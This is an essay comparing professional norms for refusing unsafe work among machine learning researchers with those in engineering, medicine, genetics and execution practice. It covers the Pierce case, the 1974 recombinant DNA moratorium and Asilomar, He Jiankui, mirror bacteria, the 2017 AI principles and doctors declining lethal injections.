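# Professional norms on safe deployment among machine learning researchers, compared with medicine, genetics, engineering and cybersecurity

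## What a professional norm is and what makes it hold

A professional norm is an expectation, written or unwritten, that members of an occupation share about what they must or must not do. Most norms are about doing the job properly, such as keeping records, being honest with clients and turning down work one lacks the skill for. A few are about whether to do a particular job at all. For example, medical associations tell doctors to take no part in executions, and in the 1970s geneticists held off on some of their own experiments because they feared the results might be dangerous.

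The same issue now arises in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer, and the basis of present-day artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who build AI systems believe that certain systems are not safe to build or release. Medicine, genetics, engineering and cybersecurity have all had members in a similar position, and their experience gives some idea of what a norm against unsafe work could achieve. Such a norm can fail because people ignore it when following it would put them at a disadvantage, or because they follow it and someone else does the work instead.

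### Professions and other occupations

A profession is an occupation with some extra features. Scholars have never quite agreed on which ones, but many accounts include these four: somebody controls who may enter, the work depends on a body of expert knowledge, members owe a duty to people other than their employer, and members discipline one another. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* uses a bridge to explain why these go together. Someone about to cross it cannot tell whether it is sound, so they have to trust the engineers who designed and inspect it. They also have to trust engineers as a group to hold each other to account, since nobody else knows enough to do it.

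A profession requires more than expert knowledge. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have bodies that license practitioners and enforce standards, while mathematics as a whole does not count as a profession.

Controlled entry usually means a licence, which is legal permission to practise that a board can withdraw. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) includes licensing among the marks of a formal profession. In *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics*, Davis (2007) thinks it is a mistake to include it, because university teaching and journalism have no licences and engineering has them only in part. Davis seems right about how people use the word "profession". For a norm of refusal, though, whether a field counts as a profession matters less than whether a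 board can end someone's career for breaking the norm. No board can do that to journalists, even though they can share strong norms.

An occupation can take on a duty to outsiders decades after it organises itself. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code that made the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation. The engineer's duty to the public was mostly to educate it. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, trace the change from that code to later ones, which require engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public".

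A code of ethics is a written statement of a profession's norms, issued by a professional association. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* distinguishes it from a code of conduct, which covers only personal behaviour such as honesty and competence, although associations use the two names loosely. The distinction matters for safety because a person can do dangerous work honestly and competently.

### Why anyone follows a norm

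Luegenbiehl and Davis consider three explanations of why professions write codes. One is that engineers were imitating lawyers and doctors, but American engineers adopted a code soon after the lawyers did and copied neither the lawyers' licensing nor their enforcement. Another is that society requires a code in return for high pay and prestige, but much of the early engineering codes covered how engineers should treat one another, which society had little reason to care about.

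They prefer to explain a code as something like a contract among the professionals themselves, which protects each member from being undercut by the others. They argue for this by imagining engineering without any shared commitment to public safety. Now and then an employer asks an engineer to do something profitable that puts people at risk. She can object, but only as a private person, and her employer can replace her with an engineer who has no objection. The employer may even treat her scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make errors. If engineers generally put safety first, she can object *as an engineer*, and she can reasonably hope that her colleagues will back her and that a replacement would raise the same objection.

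This only works if most members do behave that way, and Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that a code nobody followed would have no practical effect. They also concede that the engineering codes have little formal enforcement. Most American engineers have no licence to lose, the societies rarely expel anyone, and an engineer who breaks the code will probably suffer nothing worse than the low opinion of people who know about it. Their account therefore relies heavily on colleagues' opinion. Mittelstadt cites discouraging evidence on whether that is enough. In a meta-analysis, the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and an effect appeared only where organisations built the code into their culture and actively enforced it.

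### What a worker can do about unsafe work

A person who thinks work is unsafe can argue against it inside the organisation. If that fails, they have four other options.

Refusal means declining a particular piece of work while keeping the job, as when a bus driver will not take out a bus with bad brakes and drives a different one instead. Exit means resigning rather than doing the work, as when a cook leaves a restaurant because the owner insists on serving spoiled meat. Whistleblowing means reporting a danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, the press or the public, as when a warehouse worker sends the fire service a photograph of a chained fire door. Withholding publication means keeping back a result because of what others might do with it. For example, a locksmith who finds that a bent piece of wire opens a popular lock might leave the trick out of her online lessons.

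A profession can turn some of these from options into duties. Under the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), engineers may approve only documents that conform to applicable standards, which amounts to a duty to refuse the rest. If overruling an engineer's judgment endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate", which can mean whistleblowing. The code also forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent, except when the law or the code itself requires disclosure.

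The four courses affect the work differently. Refusal and exit deprive the employer of one person's labour. A whistleblower hopes to involve someone with the power to stop all of the work, and may keep working in the meantime. Withholding publication can slow people the researcher has never met, but only until one of them finds the same result.

### Five questions to ask of any case

Professions differ so much that comparing them needs a fixed set of questions:

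- Is the forbidden act clearly defined?
- Who can punish a breach?
- Who protects the person who refuses?
- How many people does the work need?
- Did the work stop?

*Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), decided by the Supreme Court of New Jersey, shows why each of them matters. Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho, and in 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety was then in dispute. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But everyone except Pierce then decided to go ahead, apparently after a directive from the marketing division. She said that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic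 oath. Her supervisor took her off the project and asked her to choose others. Pierce saw this as a demotion, resigned and sued.

Pierce lost, mainly because her norm defined the forbidden act too loosely. She relied on a passage of the oath that tells a doctor to "never do harm to anyone". The majority said that such general language did not specifically prohibit research that involved no human tests and could not lead to any without the government's permission. Justice Pashman, dissenting, listed more detailed texts that he thought would have covered her: the Declaration of Helsinki, the American Medical Association's research guidelines and the Nuremberg Code. The majority answered that Pierce had not relied on them.

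New Jersey's State Board of Medical Examiners could revoke a doctor's licence for gross malpractice, but protecting a doctor from her employer was a matter for the courts. The judges held that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a "clear mandate of public policy". They added that a professional code may sometimes express such a mandate, but that personal morals do not. In one of the other cases they reviewed, an X-ray technician who said she had lost her job for refusing to perform catheterisations could pursue her claim, because it would have been illegal for her to perform them. In another, a Colorado nurse who had refused to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for the patients could not pursue hers.

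The court worried that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. Pierce was one doctor, her supervisor disagreed with her, and her colleagues had already decided to carry on. The worry is reasonable when applied to individual conscience, but it is a much weaker objection to a standard that the profession has agreed on in advance, and the court left room for such a standard.

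### When refusal stops the work

Substitution is what happens when another person, firm, country or method does the refused work anyway. A little arithmetic shows how much refusal it takes to prevent it. Suppose a task needs *m* qualified people, *N* people are qualified to do it, and a share *q* of them refuses. That leaves (1 − *q*)*N* people willing. As long as this number is at least *m*, the employer can fill every place. The work stops only when

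(1 − *q*)*N* < *m*, or equivalently *q* > 1 − *m*/*N*.

Suppose a task needs one doctor and the country has 50,000. Then *m*/*N* is 0.00002, and more than 99.998% of doctors must refuse to block the task. That means every doctor has to refuse, because if 49,999 do, the share is exactly 99.998% and the one willing doctor left is enough for the task.

In a second invented example, a project needs 300 specialists and the world has 3,000. Now *m*/*N* is 0.1, so the project stops only if more than 90% of the specialists, at least 2,701 people, refuse. That is still a great many, but one willing person is no longer enough for the project to go ahead. The difficulty of stopping a project depends on the ratio of places to qualified people, so work that needs a large part of a small field is far easier to stop than work that needs one person from a large field.

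Real refusals have effects well short of the threshold, although the condition treats the outcome as all or nothing. They can delay the work while the employer looks for replacements. In Pierce's case, a three-month delay might have been enough for the safer formula to arrive. Refusals can also raise costs, because willing people who know they are scarce can ask for more money. They can attract publicity too, and a regulator or legislature that hears about a refusal may stop work that the refusers could not.

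The formula also assumes that any qualified person is as good as any other. If one step in the invented project needs 20 people with a rare skill and only 50 of the 3,000 have it, refusal by 31 of those 50 would stop the project, though they make up about 1% of the field. But *N* can also grow. If employers train newcomers or recruit abroad until there are 6,000 specialists, the threshold for the original 300 places rises from 90% to 95%.

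The features of a profession change these quantities. Where the law reserves a task for licence holders, an employer cannot increase *N* by hiring outsiders. A norm that members take seriously raises *q* for many people at once, which is the protection Luegenbiehl and Davis had in mind for their objecting engineer. The threshold is irrelevant to people who refuse only because they want no part in the work, not because they are trying to stop it.

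### Who counts as a machine learning researcher

"Machine learning researcher" covers people at universities or companies who design, train or test machine learning models, or develop methods for doing so. It includes people whose job title is engineer, since companies often split this work between researchers and engineers. It does not include people who only use AI products.

Machine learning researchers need no licence to practise, though Mittelstadt, writing about software work in general in 2019, noted some national exceptions. He found that the two large computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, had no formal sanction beyond expelling a member, who could then keep working. He also found no equivalent of the patient, whose interests a doctor must put first; a company's employees owe their main duty to its shareholders. Medicine had centuries to develop its standards, whereas AI developers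 come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations. They may also never see the effects of their design decisions, which makes it harder to say in advance which acts a norm should forbid.

Training had not filled the gap either, at least when a group of PhD students wrote an undated opinion piece for the Stanford AI Lab (SAIL) in or after 2018. They had learned how to produce publishable research, but wrote that nobody had ever explicitly instructed them to discuss its ethics.

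## How geneticists paused their own research

In 1974 eleven molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments. Their colleagues seem to have done so, even though molecular biologists then needed no licence to run experiments and no association could end a biologist's career.

### What recombinant DNA made possible

By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, at particular short sequences. Some leave ends that stick to any DNA with matching ends, so researchers could join DNA from two species that never interbreed. The result is called recombinant DNA. To copy it, a researcher attaches it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that multiplies inside bacteria, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign DNA every time it divides, and one cell can become billions overnight.

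Much of the worry came from the choice of bacterium, which was usually *Escherichia coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a laboratory strain with a gene for a toxin got into a technician, the gene might end up in bacteria that spread from person to person, though nobody knew how likely this was.

The laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the result into *E. coli*. In 1971 Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Berg lectured on the work at a summer school in Sicily the same year, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty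 people then argued about the hazards until midnight. Berg postponed the *E. coli* part of the plan.

That decision applied only to Berg's own laboratory. By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues had used a much easier method to give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance and to copy frog DNA in *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

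### The letter of July 1974

In April 1974, Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they drafted an open letter, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter asked other people not to use the recombinant DNA method for certain purposes. The method's inventors, Cohen and Boyer, also signed, although they did not belong to the original group, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes.

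The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. The first was making plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second was attaching DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

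The geneticists did not ask for a pause in most of their field. They were somewhat worried about joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, but they asked only that people weigh such experiments carefully first. A biologist who read the letter could usually tell whether it covered her next experiment. The Hippocratic oath gave Grace Pierce no such guidance when she objected to the saccharin formula.

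The signatories proposed that the pause last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to test the risks and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

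A moratorium is an agreed pause, usually until stated conditions are met. The National Library of Medicine calls this one the first in the history of science, and says that many scientists protested but all of them complied. Full compliance is hard to check because nobody inspected laboratories. But molecular biologists knew a good deal about each other's work, and results from an experiment covered by the moratorium would have been difficult to publish.

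### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with some lawyers and journalists present. They had to decide whether to end the pause, but they could not measure the danger without doing some of the experiments they had stopped because of it. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who spoke of "concentric circles of ignorance".

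They got out of the circle by matching the precautions to the estimated risk and planning to revise both as they learned more. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Level | Experiments it covers | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Biologists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be slight | No eating, drinking or smoking in the laboratory; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
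| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests it will not be much more harmful or harder to treat | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth; access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside; bacteria and plasmids that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
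| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of waste and exhaust air; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The two upper levels combine physical barriers, such as air locks, with biological ones, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive in the wild. If the two kinds of barrier fail independently, their failure rates multiply. To take invented numbers, if bacteria escaped in one experiment in a thousand and survived after one escape in a million, then one experiment in a billion would release bacteria that survived. The participants thought weakened strains could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, and they agreed to share the strains freely.

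Most of the work could resume. Researchers could again attach animal virus DNA to plasmids at the moderate level if they used weakened bacteria. They could extend the antibiotic resistance of human pathogens at the moderate or high level. Toxin genes stayed off limits, and so did DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

Some participants wanted no rules at all. James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now thought the pause should end. Joshua Lederberg, another laureate, worried that guidelines would become law. The lawyers warned that scientists might be sued if their organisms made somebody ill, which probably helped the case for written standards. In the end, nearly everyone accepted the principle of containment.

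### From a request to a condition of funding

The Asilomar statement had no legal force. Berg and colleagues urged scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies wrote codes. The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost two years after the letter. The guidelines kept four levels of physical containment and added a separate scale for biological containment. The middle level of that scale required a strain so weak that no more than about one cell in 100 million would maintain the recombinant DNA outside laboratory conditions. The guidelines also prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms.

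Anyone who wanted NIH money had to follow the guidelines, and an institution that broke them could lose its funding. Universities therefore set up biosafety committees to supervise their own scientists. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, although many said they would comply.

### Why the scientists went along

Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and their heads met at the same conferences and reviewed each other's papers. Cohen also supplied other laboratories with his plasmid, a useful material for this work, and asked them to agree not to use it for the kinds of construction that worried people. Stopping the work required enough qualified people to refuse, and the letter led nearly all of them to do so while their number was still small.

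American academic biologists also depended heavily on the NIH for funding. The NIH did not threaten anyone in July 1974, but Berg and colleagues had publicly asked its director to take up the matter, and a biologist who ignored them would soon be applying to the NIH for a grant. Commercial funding was not yet an alternative. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, during the pause, but Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until April 1976.

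Complying also required little sacrifice. About seven months passed between the letter and the end of the Asilomar meeting, and most biologists had other experiments to do. They knew a meeting was coming and what it would discuss, and rivals who were also waiting could not publish before them. An indefinite pause would have given biologists more and more reason to wonder what other laboratories were doing.

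The episode is good evidence that scientists will accept a short, narrow and general pause, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a long one. The geneticists never learned whether their agreement would have survived a finding that the experiments were dangerous and had to stop for good.

### Martin Cline, and the loosening of the rules

The NIH applied its conditions in the case of Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Cline wanted to treat beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by removing some of a patient's bone marrow, adding working genes to it and putting it back. In July 1980, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy without approval from the UCLA committee that protected research subjects. The committee rejected his proposal that same month. The treatment had no clear effect on either patient.

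Cline did the work abroad, but the NIH still funded him, and in 1981 it found that he had broken its rules on both human subjects and recombinant DNA. It required special approval of his work in those areas for three years and attached its report to his grant applications. He lost some of his grants and gave up his post as head of his division at UCLA, but kept his medical licence and his professorship. The penalty was milder than a ban from medicine, but it was public, and other gene therapy researchers heard about it. The first gene therapy trial with full US approval to treat patients did not begin until 1990.

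The recombinant DNA rules were already getting looser by the time Cline was punished. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Government scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that mice caught the virus far less easily from the bacteria than from direct exposure to it. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most routine experiments no longer needed advance approval.

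Watson later regretted signing the letter and thought the fuss had wasted everyone's time. That judgment relies on hindsight, since in 1974 the signatories did not yet have the evidence from Falmouth. One can still fault them for slowness. The research paused for seven months, but the stricter early rules delayed some harmless experiments for years.

### Who got to ask the questions

The letter and the meeting dealt only with whether the organisms might escape and make people ill. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, mentions that people were already asking whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of human beings. The organisers left such questions off the agenda, along with biological weapons.

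Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, developed the criticism in *Remembering the Future* (2015). Hurlbut argues that by defining the problem as laboratory safety, the scientists settled in advance what everybody else could reasonably debate. Only specialists can estimate the chance that a bacterium survives in a sewer, so few other people can contribute to a debate about it. He also objects to the lesson many people drew from Asilomar, that scientists should act first, experts should identify the dangers, and lawmakers should respond afterwards. He thinks the public should help decide which futures are worth pursuing, and that this decision comes before any estimate of risk.

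Berg answered this criticism more than once. The participants had three and a half days and a specific question, and he thought they would have agreed on nothing if they had also taken up the ethics of altering human beings. He also pointed out that journalists had attended and reported the arguments freely. The public became involved soon afterwards. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments while a board of local residents studied the matter. The board spent months on it, listened to scientists from both sides, and recommended early in 1977 that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

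Berg's practical argument is stronger, because a narrow request got a result and a broad one might not have. But the events in Cambridge weaken his case. Residents there mastered the technical material and reached a sensible decision, so the scientists could have included people like them earlier. Asilomar also left out the question of altering human beings, and that question persisted.

### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

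Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a place the researcher chooses. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to make babies this way until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. In a 2017 report, the US National Academies were more permissive, saying that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions.

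He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV rely on to enter cells. The medical case was poor, since clinics already routinely prevented infection by washing the sperm. One of the women gave birth to twin girls in 2018, and the news came out on 25 November, just before a second international summit, held in Hong Kong. Another woman had an edited baby in 2019.

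Several scientists abroad knew something of the plan. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, learned of the pregnancy in an email from He in April 2018. Mello replied that He was putting the child's health at risk and that he would rather not hear more, but he remained an adviser to one of He's companies until the news broke. At Stanford, Matthew Porteus reprimanded He in person, and Stephen Quake, in whose laboratory He had once worked, told him to get proper ethical approval. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist and the historian's father, argued with him over several meetings. Stanford investigated the three and cleared them in 2019, because they had taken no part in the research and had raised serious concerns with He. Michael Deem of Rice University, He's former doctoral adviser, was more closely involved. Deem told the Associated Press that he was present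 when participants gave consent, although his lawyers later denied that he had done human research on the project.

Some of these people followed the norm themselves by declining to help and telling He why. None of them publicly raised the alarm before the births. They had heard about the plan in confidence, could not be sure how far it had gone, and had no international body to report it to. In 2021 a World Health Organization advisory committee recommended setting up a way to report illegal or unregistered gene editing.

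Outsiders could not have stopped the project by refusing to help. It needed only a handful of people who knew CRISPR and in-vitro fertilisation, and thousands of laboratories and clinics had such people. He Jiankui also used private money, so he did not need approval from a funder like the NIH.

The Chinese state punished him much more heavily than the NIH had punished Cline. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. China's guidelines against implanting edited embryos specified no criminal penalty, and the legislature added a specific offence to the criminal law from March 2021. The deterrent seems to have had some effect. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who announced in 2019 that he wanted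 to edit embryos too, is not known to have produced a pregnancy.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists, including Berg, also tried to strengthen the norm by calling in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on making babies from edited embryos. Other prominent scientists preferred a regulated path to eventual use, and no formal global moratorium followed.

By 2025 companies were working openly on embryo editing. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio said they wanted to develop it, and a third company, Preventive, announced that it had raised $30 million. Its backers included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it was doing preliminary research and would not try to produce a baby unless it could show that the method was safe. Congress has barred the US regulator from considering applications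 for such trials since 2015, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at countries with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates.

In May 2025 two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Their members treat patients with genetic edits that are not inherited, and a scandal over edited babies could ruin their business, so they had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one to support a moratorium. A start-up with its own investors has less to lose from these groups' disapproval than a molecular biologist had to lose from Berg's disapproval in 1974.

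### Mirror bacteria

The mirror bacteria case has gone better so far, though nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of most of them. Their proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA of right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of this would be reversed.

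Some biologists wanted to build mirror cells, out of curiosity and because mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body and might make long-lasting drugs. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards building synthetic mirror cells and deploying them safely. The grants went to the University of California, San Diego and Yale.

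In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They reasoned that because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, reversed molecules would not fit, and the body might fail to notice or fight a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. It could feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, which exist in many natural environments and inside animals. They warned that if it escaped, it might therefore spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including people.

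They considered and rejected Asilomar's solution of using organisms that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A designer could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard. Even if it held, another scientist could remove it with comparatively little effort once the first mirror bacterium existed. They argued that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This position puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume the work and sets no date for a decision.

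The warning carried weight partly because the group included people who had themselves hoped to make mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course in 2023, Common Dreams reported. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 article by Stephen Ornes, reports that biologists at a 2019 NSF meeting recommended funding the first steps towards mirror life, and that many of those involved had reversed their position by 2024. Two members of the group wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also reports no known group working on it.

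These scientists gave up a long-term ambition, but not their careers. Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and they asked for no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which can be manufactured without mirror bacteria. They also wanted most research on non-mirror synthetic cells to continue. In 2026, researchers at Adamala's university reported that they had assembled such a cell, which could copy its genome and divide for a few generations.

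Funders helped both to produce the warning about mirror life and to respond to it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, began funding work by Kevin Esvelt of MIT on biological risks, which Ornes reports included mirror life. The U.S. government took a larger step in July 2026. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition. If a funded project turns out to meet it, they must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

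The NIH used the same method in 1976, and like the NIH's rules, the policy does not prohibit privately funded work. Stopping that work would take new legislation, according to another footnote. The agencies have 180 days to write their detailed rules, a deadline that falls in January 2027.

International bodies have mostly offered advice. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026), by scholars at the National University of Singapore, describes a March brief in which the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers recommended a global forum on mirror life. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and science, went further and called for a precautionary moratorium. Scientists met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026, but no global treaty specifically forbids creating mirror life. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of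 Mirror Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge American policymakers to start work on legislation and treaties now because both take so long.

Scientists still disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on mirror-image molecules. Where to stop matters more here than it did in 1974, because the useful research shares most of its steps with building a mirror bacterium, so a scientist who sincerely refuses to build one can still make it easier for someone else to do so.

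### Asilomar again, for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers, philosophers and company leaders at the same conference centre. They agreed on 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

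Several principles deal with safety. Teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, and systems that can improve or copy themselves should be under strict control. But the participants named no experiments to postpone and set no test for deciding when a system was too dangerous to build, so a researcher could sign the principles and continue the same project unchanged. The 1975 Asilomar conference had produced a table of precautions and a list of forbidden experiments, and within sixteen months a funding agency had turned them into rules.

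The biologists did have an easier task, because they could list the combinations of DNA that worried them. AI researchers in 2017 were mostly worried about systems that did not yet exist and might come out of ordinary work on better ones. Machine learning researchers have since developed some partial substitutes, such as staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps. Staff at AI laboratories raised the question of pace again in a 2026 letter.

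Machine learning research was also funded differently. In a 2008 essay in *Nature* looking back on Asilomar, Berg advised scientists in publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. By January 2017, many of the best-known machine learning researchers already worked for Google, Facebook, DeepMind or OpenAI, and no single public funder could have made them pause their work.

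## Doctors who refuse to take part in executions

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest medical association in the United States, has told doctors since 1980 to take no part in executions. Several states had adopted lethal injection by then, but none used it until Texas did in December 1982. Black and Sade point out in *Lethal Injection and Physicians* (2007) that hanging, shooting and electrocution need no medical skill. For a lethal injection, somebody has to find a vein, give the drugs and check that they are working, so prison officials had a new reason to want doctors involved.

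### The rule

The current version, which the AMA publishes under the title *Capital punishment*, leaves doctors free to support or oppose the death penalty. It forbids them to do anything that would directly cause a prisoner's death, that would help or supervise someone else who causes it, or that could set off an execution automatically. For lethal injection, the forbidden acts include choosing injection sites, starting an intravenous line, preparing or giving the drugs, testing the equipment and advising the staff. In other places the AMA separates acts that look much alike:

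| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Attending an execution as a doctor | Watching one in a wholly non-professional capacity |
| Monitoring the prisoner's vital signs, even remotely | Certifying the death after someone else has declared it |
| Giving tranquillisers as part of the execution procedure | Giving them beforehand, at the prisoner's request, to relieve anxiety |
| Treating a mentally incompetent prisoner so that the execution can go ahead | Treating such a prisoner to relieve extreme suffering |

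A doctor who receives a call from a prison can therefore find out whether the AMA forbids the task.

### The night California could not execute Michael Morales

In January 2006, Morales challenged California's method of execution after more than twenty years on death row for rape and murder. The state used three drugs: sodium thiopental to make the prisoner unconscious, pancuronium bromide to paralyse him and potassium chloride to stop his heart. If the thiopental failed, he would feel himself suffocating and then the potassium burning, but would be unable to move or cry out.

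The federal judge in the case, Jeremy Fogel, had already turned down two similar challenges. Fogel (2008) recalls in *In the Eye of the Storm* that he had thought the first was a ploy to delay an execution, but that the prison's own records changed his mind. The dose of thiopental should have stopped a prisoner's breathing within a minute. Gawande (2006) reports in *When Law and Ethics Collide* that six of the last eight prisoners executed in California were still breathing when staff gave them the paralysing drug.

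On 14 February Fogel gave the state a choice. It could use only sedatives, or have someone trained in general anaesthesia watch Morales throughout and confirm that he was unconscious before the second and third drugs. Otherwise it would have to postpone the execution until after a full hearing. The state chose to keep the three drugs, recruited two anaesthesiologists, one as a backup, and promised them anonymity. Until then, Fogel writes, neither side had raised medical ethics. Morales's lawyers had argued that only a trained medical professional could do the monitoring. As soon as Fogel issued his order, medical societies condemned it.

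The two doctors withdrew on 21 February, shortly before the execution was due to begin. They had agreed to observe Morales, but then learned that they would have to make him unconscious again if he woke up or seemed to be in pain. They called any such intervention "medically unethical", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Doctors Wary of Crossing Line*. Their own standard was much looser than the AMA's, which also forbade the monitoring they had accepted. The societies' criticism may have made them look harder at what they had agreed to do, although they mentioned only the task in their statement.

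Later that day, Fogel ruled that the state could use a barbiturate alone if someone licensed to give intravenous drugs, such as a nurse, injected it. Officials said they had no time to prepare. They let the death warrant expire, according to *Controversial California ruling focuses on physician role in execution* (O'Reilly, 2006). The hearing that Fogel had offered as an alternative took place in September, and in December he ordered the state to revise its procedure.

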